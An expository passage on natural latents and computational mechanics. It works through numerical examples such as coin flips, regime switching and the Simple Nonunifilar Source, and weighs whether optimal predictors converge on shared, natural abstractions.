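Wentworth and Lorell work through one numerical example of their theorem. Carol has a coin whose bias is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. She flips it 1,000 times and records the median, which shows whether heads or tails came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips.

If we treat the first batch as the past and the second as the future, the causal state is the number of heads in the first batch, because the order of the flips doesn't matter and each count gives different odds for the next batch. All 1,001 counts are equally likely, so the count has 9.97 bits of entropy. The count mediates perfectly between the batches, but it is far from redundant. Someone who has seen only the second batch still has about 6.1 bits of uncertainty about the first count, because both batches vary randomly around the true bias. The two batches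 therefore share only about 3.9 bits of information.

The median behaves in the opposite way. Wentworth and Lorell calculated the probability of every pair of counts and found that the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first median. They checked this with a rough estimate. The two batches' medians are likely to disagree only if the bias is within about 0.03 of one half. That has a probability of about 0.06, and the uncertainty in that range is close to 1 bit, so the average uncertainty is about 0.06 bits. But the median has only 1 bit of entropy, so it leaves unexplained about 2.9 of the 3.9 bits that the batches share.

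There are many options between the median and the full count. We can divide the possible counts into equal ranges and record only which range the count falls in:

| Latent | Redundancy error (bits) | Mediation error (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 ranges (the median) | 0.06 | 2.94 |
| 4 ranges | 0.16 | 2.04 |
| 8 ranges | 0.35 | 1.23 |
| 16 ranges | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| All 1,001 counts | 6.1 | 0 |

Of these, using 16 ranges gives the smallest total error, about 1.3 bits. With 32 ranges, the total rises to about 1.6 bits because neighbouring ranges become too narrow to tell apart using the second batch.

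In this example, the bias mediates exactly between the batches and the median is redundant to within 0.058 bits, so the theorem guarantees that the bias determines the median to within 0.12 bits. The sharper bound gives 0.058 bits, because the first batch determines its own median and so one of the redundancy errors is zero. The actual error is about 0.041 bits.

### A regime that rarely changes

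A causal state can take infinitely many values even when almost all the information that past and future share fits into a single bit. Suppose a coin has two hidden regimes. It lands heads with probability 0.9 in one and 0.1 in the other, and before each flip the regime has a 1 in 10,000 chance of switching.

The regime at the cut mediates exactly between past and future, and it has 1 bit of entropy. It is also nearly redundant. The majority result of the next eleven flips gives the wrong regime at most 0.14% of the time, including cases where the regime switches during those flips. The future therefore leaves at most 0.016 bits of uncertainty about the regime, and so does the past.

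An optimal predictor doesn't know the regime and has to keep a probability for it. After a long run of heads, it is almost certain that the regime favours heads. One tail barely changes that, but each further tail multiplies the odds on the other regime by about nine:

| Tails in a row after a long run of heads | Probability that the regime favours heads | Approximate probability that the next flip is heads |
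|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99999 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.917 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 0.549 | 0.54 |
| 5 | 0.119 | 0.20 |

Two pasts that lead to different probabilities for the regime give different odds for the next flip, so they belong to different causal states. There are infinitely many of these states, because each additional head in a run raises the probability slightly, however long the run already is.

But past and future share at most 1 bit, since the regime mediates between them, and at least 0.97 bits, since each nearly determines the regime. The rest of the causal state records how sure the predictor should be, which matters mostly in the few flips around a regime switch or during an unlikely run of flips. If we replace the causal state with the majority result of the last eleven flips, the new latent is still a function of the past, and its redundancy and mediation errors are at most about 0.03 bits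 each.

This is a case of what Wentworth and Lorell call timescale separation. They consider a Markov chain over a number of steps in which one component of its state almost certainly stays the same while the rest mixes thoroughly. They argue informally that this component should be an approximate natural latent between the first state and the last. Here, that component is the regime, which typically lasts for thousands of flips and takes an observer about ten to identify. If we hide 100 flips between past and future, the regimes on either side still share 0.92 bits. Hiding 1,000 leaves 0.56 bits and hiding 10,000 leaves 0.013, so whether the regime counts as a natural latent depends on how far apart the parts are.

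The example also contradicts part of the argument in *Natural latent maximizes sum of mutual information with each observable*. The post correctly points out that a latent can be enlarged to the size of the largest redund without any redundancy error, and shrunk to the size of the smallest mediator without any mediation error, so the real trade-off lies between these two sizes. But it then concludes that an approximate natural latent exists exactly when the range between them is narrow. In the regime example, any past can occur with any future, so the largest exact redund is a constant with zero entropy, while any exact mediator has at least 0.97 bits. The range is almost as wide as it could be, yet the regime is very nearly a natural latent.

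### Does a noisy natural latent imply a deterministic one?

The regime and the coin's bias both contain information that the observed flips don't determine. Research on natural latents therefore uses two definitions, which differ only in the redundancy errors:

| | Stochastic natural latent | Deterministic natural latent |
|---|---|---|
| Redundancy errors | I(L; X1 given X2) and I(L; X2 given X1) | H(L given X1) and H(L given X2) |
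| Mediation error | I(X1; X2 given L) | I(X1; X2 given L) |

The coin's bias is continuous, so no finite number of flips determines it exactly, and its deterministic redundancy error is infinite. Its stochastic redundancy error is only about half a bit for each batch of flips, because adding the second batch halves the variance of the estimate. Its mediation error is zero, so its stochastic errors total about 1 bit. Under the deterministic definition, the best latent in the table of ranges has a total error of 1.3 bits.

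The deterministic version gives a better guarantee for translation. *Minimal motivation of natural latents* notes that if Alice's latent satisfies only the stochastic conditions, it is a stochastic function of Bob's. Bob could generate values with the right probabilities, but he couldn't determine the actual value of Alice's latent. In their post on the paper, Wentworth and Lorell call an earlier draft built on stochastic latents mediocre because this limitation required a confusing caveat throughout.

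The difference between stochastic and deterministic natural latents would matter little if every stochastic one came with a deterministic one that was almost as good. This is true when the conditions hold exactly. In April 2025, Wentworth and Lorell offered $500 for a proof of the approximate case. That August they published their own proof, in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, and closed the bounty. They first replaced the latent with a resampled one that satisfied one redundancy condition exactly. They then took a latent whose errors couldn't all be reduced at once, and merged any of its values that gave the same probabilities for the first part. They believed the errors would grow by a factor of at most nine.

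Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen spent about 20 hours working through the proof before they found a fatal flaw in one step, as they describe in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (2026). With Lorell's help, they strengthened their counterexamples until they showed that the error from this step could be unboundedly large. The conjecture remained open, because a deterministic latent might still exist even if that method failed to find it.

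Harwood and Gillen searched for counterexamples by computer. For two parts with two possible values each, the best deterministic latent never had more than about 1.82 times the total error of the best stochastic one. For parts with three possible values each, the largest ratio they found was about 1.79, but this search was less reliable because the optimizer often got stuck.

They also looked for simple deterministic latents that exist for any two parts. A constant has an error of I(X1;X2), a copy of the first part has an error of H(X1|X2), and a copy of the second has an error of H(X2|X1). The best deterministic latent is therefore always at least as good as the best of these three. A reader pointed out that the best of the three can still be very poor. For example, if two strings of 2k random bits share their first k bits and are otherwise independent, all three errors are k bits. The shared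 half, however, is an exact natural latent.

In August 2026, after about a month of work with language models, Lorell published a new proof written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. The theorem is that for any two parts with finitely many values, and any latent, there is a deterministic latent whose three errors add up to at most C times the sum of the original latent's three stochastic errors. The constant C is the same for every system, so the result covers blocks of past and future of any length. A reader who had independently written a formal statement of the same conjecture confirmed that Lorell's proof also establishes that version.

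Lorell's first value for C was 1,771. Contributors have since reported lowering it to 96, and one reported that it can't be below 1.948. A value of 96 is too large to be useful in many cases. In the regime example, the stochastic errors add up to at most 0.03 bits, so the theorem guarantees a deterministic latent with a total error of at most about 3 bits. But a latent that always takes the same value has an error of at most 1 bit. With C = 2, the guarantee would be about 0.06 bits, which is the error that the majority of the last eleven flips achieves.

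The theorem limits only the sum of the errors, and a stronger version that treats them separately is false. Suppose X1 is a fair coin flip and X2 is a copy of it that is wrong 10% of the time. Let the latent reveal X1 1% of the time and otherwise be blank. Its mediation error is 0.526 bits, and its redundancy errors total only 0.005 bits. A constant latent has a mediation error of 0.531 bits, which is all the information the two parts share, so a deterministic latent that matches 0.526 bits can't be constant. But every non-constant deterministic latent has redundancy errors totaling at least 0.469 bits. The gap exists because a random latent can hold a small fraction of a bit by revealing a fact only occasionally, while a deterministic latent has to include the fact or leave it out. If the random latent reveals X1 even more rarely, the ratio between the two redundancy totals can be made as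 large as one likes.

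## Do all optimal predictors share one internal state?

Two optimal predictors of a process can store different information about it. If a predictor's internal state depends only on the past, that state determines the causal state, but the reverse need not hold. Other variables explain everything that past and future share without being summaries of the past, and knowing one of these may leave most of the causal state undetermined.

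### Every optimal predictor determines the causal state

Shalizi and Crutchfield call a rival way of sorting pasts prescient if, for every length L, its groups leave no more uncertainty about the next L symbols than the causal states do. Their refinement lemma is the result that every prescient rival subdivides the causal states. The proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose one group contains pasts from two causal states. The group's forecast is then a mixture of the two states' forecasts.
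2. The entropy of a mixture is higher than the average entropy of the distributions in it, unless those distributions are all the same.
3. Two causal states always give different forecasts at some length L. At that length the mixed group leaves more uncertainty than the causal states do, so the rival is not prescient.

In the Golden Mean Process with p = 1/2, merging states A and B leaves 0.918 bits of uncertainty about the next symbol, while keeping them apart leaves 0.667 bits on average.

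The lemma requires good forecasts at every length. In the Random Insertion Process with fair bits, the next symbol is equally likely to be 0 or 1 from both the Start and Insert states. The two states differ only in what follows that symbol, so a predictor that makes a single forecast of the next symbol can merge them.

The lemma usually also applies to a predictor that repeatedly forecasts one symbol at a time. Suppose the predictor updates its state using only its old state and the symbol it has just seen, and each of its one-symbol forecasts is as good as a forecast from the whole past. The probability of any longer string is the product of these one-symbol probabilities, and the current state determines all of them for a given string. The state therefore predicts futures of every length optimally, as the lemma requires.

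Since a prescient rival R determines S+, its entropy splits into two parts:

H(R) = C + H(R | S+)

The second part can't be negative, so no optimal predictor of this kind stores less than C bits. If one stores exactly C bits, the second part is zero, so R and S+ determine each other. These two results are Shalizi and Crutchfield's theorems that the causal states are minimal and unique.

So the state of each of these predictors determines the causal state S+. Their states need not share any other information, because the causal state is itself an optimal predictor, so anything that every optimal predictor's state determines must be a function of S+.

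### Optimal predictors with spare memory

The refinement lemma is about groups of pasts, but a predictor might also use randomness. Let its state R be a function of the past and of noise independent of the whole process. R is optimal if, once we know R, the past gives no further help in predicting the future.

Such a state also determines S+. If a past can occur with a value r of the state R, the odds for the future given both equal the odds given the past alone, because the noise is unrelated to the process. They also equal the odds given r alone, because R is optimal. All pasts that can occur with r therefore give the same odds for the future, so they belong to the same causal state.

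Crutchfield, Ellison and colleagues (2010), in *Synchronization and Control in Intrinsic and Designed Computation*, compare several models of the Golden Mean Process that all generate exactly the same sequences. Here are three of their sizes at p = 1/2:

| Predictor's state | Memory (bits) | Memory beyond C (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| The last symbol (the causal state) | 0.918 | 0 |
| The last two symbols | 1.585 | 0.667 |
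| One of four states, two for each causal state | 1.918 | 1 |

The second predictor remembers a real fact about the past that doesn't help it forecast. The third holds a bit that is unrelated to the sequence. Every history, however long, is compatible with exactly two of its states, and the two are equally likely. It is as if the predictor had tossed a coin before it started and remembered the result ever since. Crutchfield and colleagues call this gauge information, by analogy with the arbitrary choices of description in physics, and define it as the uncertainty about a model's state that remains given the entire past and future. (Their summary table lists a crypticity of 5/3 bits for the third model, but their own theorem gives 2/3. The larger figure includes the gauge bit.)

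An optimal predictor can have any amount of spare memory. One that remembers the whole past is optimal, and for most random processes its state has infinite entropy. So optimal prediction alone does not make a system's state small, and some separate pressure, such as a limit on storage, is needed.

Storing more than prediction requires can also make a predictor's next state more uncertain given its current one. Shalizi and Crutchfield proved that, among optimal predictors, this uncertainty is lowest for the causal states. In the Golden Mean Process, it is 0.667 bits for the causal states. It is 1.667 bits for a predictor that stores the last symbol and a fresh coin toss at every step, although its forecasts are just as good.

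Only exactly optimal predictors are guaranteed to determine S+. In the earlier example of a coin with two rarely changing regimes, the majority result of the last eleven flips is a nearly optimal predictor. But it takes only two values, so it can't determine a causal state that takes infinitely many.

### Mediators that are not built from the past

Every optimal predictor mediates between past and future, but so do many variables that are not predictors, such as the retrodictive causal state S-. Someone who starts watching after the cut between past and future could use S- to infer what came before.

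The hidden state of a generator is another example. A generator is a machine that moves at random between states and emits a symbol at each step. Its earlier states and symbols can influence the future only through its current state. Past and future are therefore independent given the current state, so that state is always a mediator.

Neither kind of mediator has to determine S+. In the proof for noisy predictors, knowing R didn't change the odds for the future once we knew the past. That step fails here, because S- and a generator's state may both contain information about the future that the past doesn't.

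### The Simple Nonunifilar Source

The Simple Nonunifilar Source, a two-state generator, shows how different a generator's state and a predictor's state can be. From state A, it emits a 1 and either stays in A or moves to B. From state B, it either emits a 1 and stays in B, or emits a 0 and returns to A. Each choice has probability 1/2.

The source spends half its time in each state, so its state has 1 bit of entropy. But an observer who knows the source is in A and then sees a 1 can't tell whether it has moved. The machine is therefore not unifilar, which gives the source its name.

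A 0 always puts the source back in A. An observer can therefore forget everything before the last 0 and only has to count the 1s since then. Suppose there have been n of them. The probability that the source is still in A and has emitted n 1s is 1/2ⁿ, because it must have chosen to stay every time. The probability that it is now in B is n/2ⁿ, because it could have moved on any of the n steps. The odds on B against A are therefore n to 1:

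| 1s since the last 0 | Probability of state B | Probability that the next symbol is 0 | How often this count occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 3/16 |
| 3 | 3/4 | 3/8 | 1/8 |
| n | n/(n + 1) | n/(2n + 2) | (n + 1)/2ⁿ⁺² |

Each count gives different odds for the next symbol, so there are infinitely many causal states, one for each count. High counts are rare enough that the entropy is still finite. The last column sums to C = 2.711 bits, which agrees with the figure of about 2.71 in *Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes* (2014). As that paper notes, calculating the statistical complexity from the two-state generator would incorrectly give 1 bit.

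According to *Bayesian Structural Inference for Hidden Processes* (2013), every unifilar model of this source needs infinitely many states. The paper fits machines with one to five states to the source's output. None of these can be the true model, so the paper predicts that the estimate of C will rise as the sample grows.

The excess entropy can be worked out in the same way. The past matters only through n, and the future matters only through m, the number of 1s before the next 0. Between two 0s, the source moves from A to B on exactly one of the n + m 1s, and each is equally likely. The probability of finding n 1s before the cut and m after it is therefore:

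P(n, m) = (n + m)/2ⁿ⁺ᵐ⁺³

The mutual information between n and m is E = 0.147 bits, so the crypticity is 2.711 − 0.147 = 2.564 bits. An optimal predictor therefore stores about 18 times as much information as the past and future share, and about 95% of what it stores can't be inferred from the future.

### Oracular information

The generator's single bit doesn't contradict the theorem that the causal states are minimal, because no observer can calculate that bit from the past. Crutchfield and colleagues call the part of a model's state that bears on the future but isn't available from the past its oracular information:

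ζ = I(state; future | past)

The information a state gives about the future beyond what the past gives is zero for the causal states, and for any state that depends only on the past and independent noise. For a mediator, it equals the information the state shares with the future, minus the excess entropy E.

In the Simple Nonunifilar Source, oracular information comes from a move that has already happened inside the source but hasn't yet affected the output. Suppose the last three symbols were 1s. From the output alone, an observer gives a 3/8 chance that the next symbol is 0. Someone who could see the hidden state would know that the next symbol must be 1 if the source was still in A, and would give 0 a chance of 1/2 if it was in B. On average, seeing the hidden state reduces the uncertainty about the next symbol from 0.678 to 0.5 bits.

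The state shares 0.3557 bits with the future, of which 0.1472 bits are also available from the past, so the oracular information is 0.2085 bits. The full bit splits as follows:

| Part of the generator's state | Bits |
|---|---|
| Available from the past and from the future | 0.1472 |
| Available from the past but not the future | 0.2085 |
| Available from the future but not the past (oracular) | 0.2085 |
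| Not available even from both (gauge) | 0.4358 |

The gauge part exists because even the full sequence doesn't show which of the 1s between two 0s marked the move to B.

Oracular information depends on the model as well as the process. The epsilon-machine of the Golden Mean Process has none, but Crutchfield and colleagues give a generator of the same process whose state contains a third of a bit of oracular information.

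Some researchers have taken the small size of such generators as evidence that they describe a process more naturally. Crutchfield and colleagues object that this comparison leaves out the oracular information needed to use the generator's state. A user without it has to keep a belief state instead, which takes as much memory as the causal state. In the source, the belief state is the probability of B, which differs for each count of 1s. *Information Symmetries in Irreversible Processes* (2011) makes the related point that the states of a nonunifilar model are not sufficient statistics for the past. A sufficient statistic is a summary of the past that keeps everything relevant to the future.

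Crutchfield and colleagues still accept that a small generator may be better for some purposes. Someone who wants to produce the sequence and has plenty of random numbers but little memory needs only the two states.

### The translation theorem

Wentworth and Lorell's theorem about Alice and Bob covers all of these mediators. Alice can guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever mediator he uses, if and only if her latent is natural over X1 and X2. The theorem requires Alice and Bob to agree about X1 and X2, but they may disagree about other observables.

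If Alice's latent is natural, the guarantee follows from the theorem that a mediator determines every redund.

For the other direction, suppose Alice has the guarantee. It must hold for every latent Bob is allowed to use, including a copy of X1, which mediates between X1 and X2 as the copy of the first flip did in the coin drawer. So X1 determines Alice's latent. Bob could also have chosen X2, so X2 determines it too. Alice's latent is therefore a redund, and since it is also a mediator, it is natural.

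The same step works when the guarantee is approximate. If Alice can guarantee that at most ε bits of her latent remain uncertain given Bob's, then each of her redundancy errors is at most ε.

Now let X1 be the past, X2 the future and Alice's latent the causal state S+. If Bob chooses X1 as his latent, it determines S+. If he chooses X2, it determines S+ only when the crypticity is zero. An optimal predictor can therefore guarantee that every mediator determines its minimal state only for processes with zero crypticity, such as the Even Process, whose causal state is an exact natural latent.

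One may object that no forecaster could use the future as its internal state. Wentworth and Lorell claim only that natural latents are the most general solution "absent further constraints", and requiring Bob to build his latent from the past is such a constraint. Under that constraint, Bob's latent is an optimal predictor, so it determines S+ however cryptic the process is. The guarantee fails when Bob may have other evidence, for example because he began watching after the cut, or because he built the source and can see its hidden state. Shalizi and Crutchfield rule out such cases by assuming that predictions use only the process's past.

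### Crypticity measures the worst loss in translation

When the guarantee fails, the sharper bound from the approximate theorem gives the cost. Whichever exact mediator Bob uses, at most χ bits of Alice's causal state can be missing from it, and both S- and the future itself reach that limit. If his latent has a mediation error of ε, the loss is at most χ + ε. Here is how much is missing for five mediators in the Simple Nonunifilar Source:

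| Bob's mediator | Its entropy (bits) | Uncertainty about S+ that remains (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| The whole past | infinite | 0 |
| The predictive causal state S+ | 2.711 | 0 |
| The generator's hidden state | 1 | 2.356 |
| The retrodictive causal state S- | 2.711 | 2.564 |
| The whole future | infinite | 2.564 |

The hidden state does slightly better than the future because it contains 0.2085 bits about the past that the future lacks, which reduce the loss by the same amount. But it still leaves Bob uncertain about 87% of Alice's state. In the other direction, Alice's causal state leaves 0.644 bits of uncertainty about Bob's one-bit state. So neither can work out the other's latent, even though both models give every sequence the same probability.

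The loss depends on which state we are translating. In the Random Insertion Process with fair bits, the predictive state has less than half the redundancy error of the retrodictive state, so it is the safer choice if others need to recover it from their own mediators.

An optimal predictor that stores more than it needs has a larger maximum loss. If its state R is a function of the past, R shares exactly E bits with the future, so the same bound gives a maximum loss of H(R) − E. Since H(R) is never less than C, the causal state has the smallest maximum loss of all such predictors. In the Golden Mean Process, Bob may be missing up to 0.667 bits of a state that records only the last symbol, and up to 1.333 bits of one that records the last two.

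## Does optimal prediction lead to natural abstractions?

Optimal predictors that observe the same process agree on its causal state, but other agents with equally good models of the data may be unable to infer that state. Researchers who expect different minds to converge on shared concepts make stronger claims, which differ from one another.

### What the hypotheses claim

Wentworth stated the natural abstraction hypothesis, which he regards as empirical, in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021). He proposed that for most systems, the information relevant far away is much lower-dimensional than the system itself, and that these small summaries are the high-level concepts people use. He also proposed that a wide variety of cognitive architectures will learn approximately the same concepts. If both claims are true, AI systems will reliably learn roughly the concepts that humans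 have, which Wentworth thinks would make alignment much simpler.

Chan and colleagues separate the idea that many systems learn similar abstractions, which they call the universality hypothesis, from the idea that redundant information is the right mathematical description of those abstractions. Their version of universality allows different systems to learn different subsets of a common set of abstractions, as long as a general-purpose mind could learn the rest when it needed to. For example, someone who has never seen snow lacks the concept but can learn it from a few examples.

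Wentworth and Lorell (2025) suggest that many optimized systems will often use natural latents "when they exist". They offer this as an intuitive expectation and say the question wasn't their main focus.

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung, Wang and colleagues, 2024) proposes that neural networks with different objectives, data and types of input are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, meaning the joint distribution over the events that generate the data. But two models can agree on a distribution and still explain it with different latents, so the claim needs a further reason for the internal representations to agree. One reason the paper suggests is that networks are known to be biased towards simple functions, which should help them find the same representation if the laws behind the data are simple.

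### From good prediction to shared concepts

An argument that runs from optimal prediction to shared human concepts needs five steps:

| Step | When it holds |
|---|---|
| An optimal predictor's state determines the causal state | Always, if the state depends only on the past and independent noise |
| The predictor stores little else | When something limits its memory |
| The causal state is a natural latent | When the crypticity is zero |
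| Other minds can work out the natural latent from their own models | Always, if they agree on the probabilities and the parts, and their latents mediate |
| The natural latent is a concept that people use | Only observation can show this |

The argument usually fails at the third step, because most random processes are cryptic. Part of the conclusion still holds, because every mediator determines every redund. The state of an optimal predictor therefore always determines any fact that past and future have exactly in common. The Golden Mean Process has no such fact, but in the Random Insertion Process with fair bits, the fact is whether the closing 1 of a block comes next, and it makes up 0.971 of the 1.522 bits in the causal state.

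Two predictors with minimal memory still represent the Golden Mean Process in the same way, because both store the last symbol. Agreement between predictors is therefore weak evidence for natural latents. If two trained networks represent the same thing, that may be only because both learned to predict the same data.

Imperfect predictors are a better test, since no real system predicts optimally. Suppose a predictor's state lacks ε bits of the information that the past gives about the future. Its mediation error is then ε, so by the same theorem its state leaves at most ε bits of uncertainty about any exact redund. This limit does not apply to causal states. In the Golden Mean Process at p = 0.9, a predictor with no memory lacks only 0.013 bits of information about the future but all 0.439 bits of the causal state. Nearly optimal predictors must therefore agree on exact natural latents,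 but they can differ almost completely in their information about a cryptic causal state.

The loss ε covers the whole future, whereas developers usually train networks on their average loss per symbol. For example, a sequence might consist of fair coin flips except that every millionth symbol has the same value, either always 0 or always 1. The positions of these repeated symbols and their shared value make up an exact natural latent of about 21 bits. But a system that treats every symbol as a fair flip loses only one bit per million symbols, so training would do very little to make it learn the latent.

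### Which pressures favour redundancy?

Optimizing for prediction alone does not favor a state that other systems could recover from the future, so any tendency to use such a state must come from some other pressure.

Wentworth and Lorell argue that a system with limited bandwidth between its inputs and its predictions will tend to use the smallest mediator. *Maximum redund=Maximal redund, Minimum mediator=Minimal mediator, & Naturality=Shrinking regimes of tradeoffs* supports this argument by proving that if some mediator is a function of every other mediator, then so is the mediator with the least entropy, up to a small error. Such a mediator is always a natural latent, so saving memory leads to the natural latent if there is one. If there isn't, the smallest mediator may not be unique. In the Golden Mean Process, the predictive and retrodictive states have the same entropy and neither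 determines the other. A limit on memory doesn't favor either, although someone who has seen only the past can build only the predictive states.

A bandwidth limit does favour redundancy when it is tight enough to make the system give up some accuracy. In the information bottleneck, one bit of prediction counts as much as β bits of storage. Each stored bit of an exact redund gives a full bit of prediction, because the future reveals all of it, so it is worth storing whenever β is above 1. Other information gives less. In the Random Insertion Process, the future reveals whether the state was Start or Insert only half of the time, so a stored bit about that distinction gives half a bit of prediction on average and is worth storing only when β is above 2. The best summary is therefore exactly the largest redund for β between 1 and 2, and the whole causal state above 2. Two systems with different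 memory budgets can share the redund and differ in the rest of what they store.

Wentworth and Lorell also argue that systems that need to be robust to individual inputs tend to track the largest redund. The parts here are different pieces of what the system observes, such as two cameras or two stretches of the past. A predictor of the Golden Mean Process at p = 1/2 that misses the last symbol has 0.667 bits of uncertainty left about a state with 0.918 bits of entropy. For the coin with two rarely changing regimes, missing one flip hardly matters, because the earlier flips also reveal the regime. The need for robustness encourages a system to track redundant facts, but it doesn't stop the system from also using fragile information when it is available.

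Agents who see different parts of the world need redundancy to communicate. If one person has seen only the past of a process and another has seen only its future, redunds are the only things about the process that both can be certain of. Wentworth and Lorell point out that babies learn words from a handful of examples. A one-megabyte image contains 8 million bits, so there are 2^(2^8,000,000) ways to sort all such images into those that show a dog and those that don't. A few examples can't single out one way of sorting them, so a child must already have a short list of likely meanings. People who have seen different dogs must also have lists that largely match.

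This is good evidence that humans share concepts, but Chan and colleagues note that similarities between human minds are only weak evidence about minds in general. The need to communicate also has a more direct effect on agents' words than on the states they use for their own predictions.

Distance is the pressure closest to Wentworth's original hypothesis. Chan and colleagues give the example of a mouse fleeing a cat. The movements of the cat's individual hairs never affect the mouse in a way it could predict, while the cat's position and direction do. Over very long gaps in time, only information in conserved quantities survives, and these quantities are redundant over time.

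A short gap between past and future can reduce the information they share without simplifying the state an optimal predictor needs. Hiding a few symbols of the Even Process leaves past and future with almost nothing in common, but an exactly optimal predictor still has to store the whole causal state, because the two states give slightly different odds for the symbols after the gap. Distance therefore simplifies the state only for a predictor that can ignore tiny gains in accuracy.

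### Who chooses the parts?

Wentworth and Lorell's translation theorem assumes that the agents divide the world into the same parts. Chan and colleagues object that the choice of parts can create or remove redundancy. Suppose two particles are always on the same side of some point. Either position is enough to determine the side, so the side is redundant over the two positions. But physicists also describe particles by their centre of mass and the distance between them, and the distance doesn't determine the side.

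If the two positions are normally distributed with equal variance and a correlation of 0.9, they share 1.2 bits of information, but their average and difference share none.

Wentworth replied that the universe has a strongly preferred division, because its causal structure is local. For example, he argued, it makes little sense to use variables that mix the states of several distant places. The critics still thought it perfectly reasonable to describe many particles by their centre of mass and their distances from it, even though this mixes all the particles together.

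The objection is weaker against causal states. Reversibly recoding the past and the future separately doesn't change them, because pasts that gave the same odds for the future still do. Only a code that mixes past and future would change them, and a predictor can't compute such a code before seeing the future. However, someone still has to decide what the sequence records.

In 2026, critics of the platonic representation hypothesis focused their criticism on the choice of data. Every training set contains what people chose to record, with instruments that people designed, at scales that interest them. Adding satellite images and medical scans broadens the data, but these are still human measurements. The critics concluded that networks are converging on the statistics of the human-scale world, and that an agent with other data might converge on something else. The results on optimal predictors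 are consistent with this, since they guarantee agreement only between predictors of the same process.

The critics also doubted that physics provides a single set of abstractions. They argued that even temperature depends on how one groups the detailed states of a gas into larger ones, and that theories describing different scales don't always fit together smoothly.

Wentworth (2025) takes the opposite view of the gas in *The Plan*. He argues that, for any real observer, collisions soon erase all information except the conserved quantities, so a human, an alien and a superintelligence could all predict the gas equally well. The argument is strong for gases, but it depends on chaos erasing everything else, and most everyday concepts have no comparable derivation.

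### Is redundancy too strict, or not specific enough?

A single atom isn't enough to identify a dog, because an atom in the same state could be part of a cat. So "this is a dog" isn't redundant over atoms. Larger chunks work better, especially if they contain DNA, but they don't solve the problem in general. In a precisely engineered tiny machine, the position of one arm may be compatible with several overall states, and there may be no small piece that is enough to determine which one the machine is in.

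The proponents have accepted that requiring every part to reveal the latent is too strict for most everyday concepts. Wentworth's older definition requires only that a fact can be recovered after losing any one part. This is too loose, since one can remove far more than one atom and still recognize a dog. The proponents have considered requiring that most random samples of, say, 2% of the parts reveal the latent. But one can construct variables in which any 2% of the parts determine a message while no single part gives any information about it. This construction needs parts with enormous entropy, so limiting each part's entropy might rule it out, though they haven't proved that.

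The definition also makes it hard to separate one concept from another. If the temperature and the rotational velocity of a gear are both redundant over its patches, then so is any weighted sum of the two, and Chan and colleagues note that the mathematics gives no reason to prefer the familiar quantities. The universality hypothesis requires a roughly discrete set of concepts, because otherwise every mind could choose a slightly different mixture.

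*The Plan* partially answers this by looking for components of a summary that are natural over different chunks of the system. Suppose two pistons of gas push against each other. Chunks within one piston share its temperature and pressure, while the two pistons may share only the pressure. Comparing the two sets of parts identifies pressure as a separate variable. Wentworth says that this works "to some extent", but a gear whose patches share both quantities does not allow such a comparison by itself.

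### Knowing a concept in principle and in practice

When one latent determines another, someone with unlimited computing power could translate the first into the second. Chan and colleagues point out that the translation might take too much computation to carry out. Their example is a one-way permutation, a reversible scrambling function that is easy to compute but extremely hard to undo. The scrambled message contains all the information in the original, so the two determine each other, but nobody could recover the original from it in practice.

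The same gap applies to optimal predictors. One predictor could store the causal state and another a scrambled copy of it. Each stored state would be a function of the other, and both predictors would use the minimum memory, but an engineer who understood the first might not understand the second. The information-theoretic results therefore don't show that humans will find an AI system's concepts easy to interpret. Wentworth agreed with this criticism in 2023, and *The Plan* still lists which representations are natural as an unsolved question.

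Chan and colleagues also noted that no form of the universality hypothesis had a selection theorem, which is a proof that a given pressure produces a given internal structure. Shalizi and Crutchfield came close to one for a narrower claim by showing that a system that predicts optimally with the least possible memory must store the causal states. Extending this to natural latents would require showing that the relevant parts of the world have low crypticity, which depends on the world and not on the predictor.

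The optimal predictor also has to be learnable. A reader of *The Plan* argued that real learning algorithms improve a system in small local steps, so they struggle to find solutions whose parts are useless until all of them are in place. The reader's example is subset parity, where the task is to report whether a hidden selection of input bits contains an odd number of 1s. Gradient descent, the standard way to train networks, needs a number of steps that grows exponentially with the size of the solution. An optimal predictor would have to encode the rule, but training might never find it.

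### Concepts that depend on the mind

Another reader of *The Plan* objected that some abstractions are natural only for minds built in a certain way. "Love" and "humor", for example, may be more natural for humans than for AI systems. This matters for Wentworth's alignment plan, which involves finding a suitable target among an AI's own concepts. Concepts like love and humor might still be redundant over human behaviour, because many people act on them, and an AI would then need to track them to predict people. This is a weaker answer to the reader's other worry, about how people would apply their values to new situations. That seems to depend on how human minds work, and data about past behaviour may not determine it.

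A second disagreement is about diagrams. Wentworth asks why people describe so many systems, such as electronic circuits, with boxes and connecting lines, and whether all high-level abstractions take this form. One reader answered that humans can't keep track of many interacting causes at once, so they draw diagrams only for systems with few enough causes to follow. This reader's example was that no textbook uses a diagram to explain why methanol freezes at −98°C and not −96°C, because the diagram would need a vast number of arrows. Another reader thought a textbook could explain the freezing point to within about ten degrees. If the first reader is right, some familiar abstractions result from the limits of human working memory, and a mind with more of it might not use them.

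*Abstractions are not Natural* disputes the general claim that a wide variety of systems should be expected to converge on the same abstractions. In debates over such objections, some defenders have said the hypothesis is about which kinds of environment are common. Critics have then asked what could count as evidence against it, if examples of systems that fail to converge don't. The subset version of universality is easier to test. It would be evidence against this version if a capable system relied on concepts that people couldn't learn even after seeing the relevant part of the world, though some concepts might just be too large for a human mind.

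### Agents that care about different futures

A causal state keeps every difference between pasts that changes the probability of any future, but an agent usually cares about only some futures.

Suppose an agent watches two independent sequences, the alternating sequence and the Even Process. The causal state of the pair consists of the phase of the alternating sequence and the parity of the Even Process, 1.918 bits in total, and both are exact natural latents over past and future. An agent that needs to predict only the alternating sequence can store just the phase, and one that needs to predict only the Even Process can store just the parity. Each agent predicts its sequence optimally, but their states share no information.

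The subset version of universality allows for this, because each agent has learned a different natural latent and could learn the other. But an agent's interests can also lead it to a state that isn't natural for anyone. An agent that cares only about the next symbol of the Golden Mean Process must remember the last symbol, and later symbols often don't determine what that symbol was.
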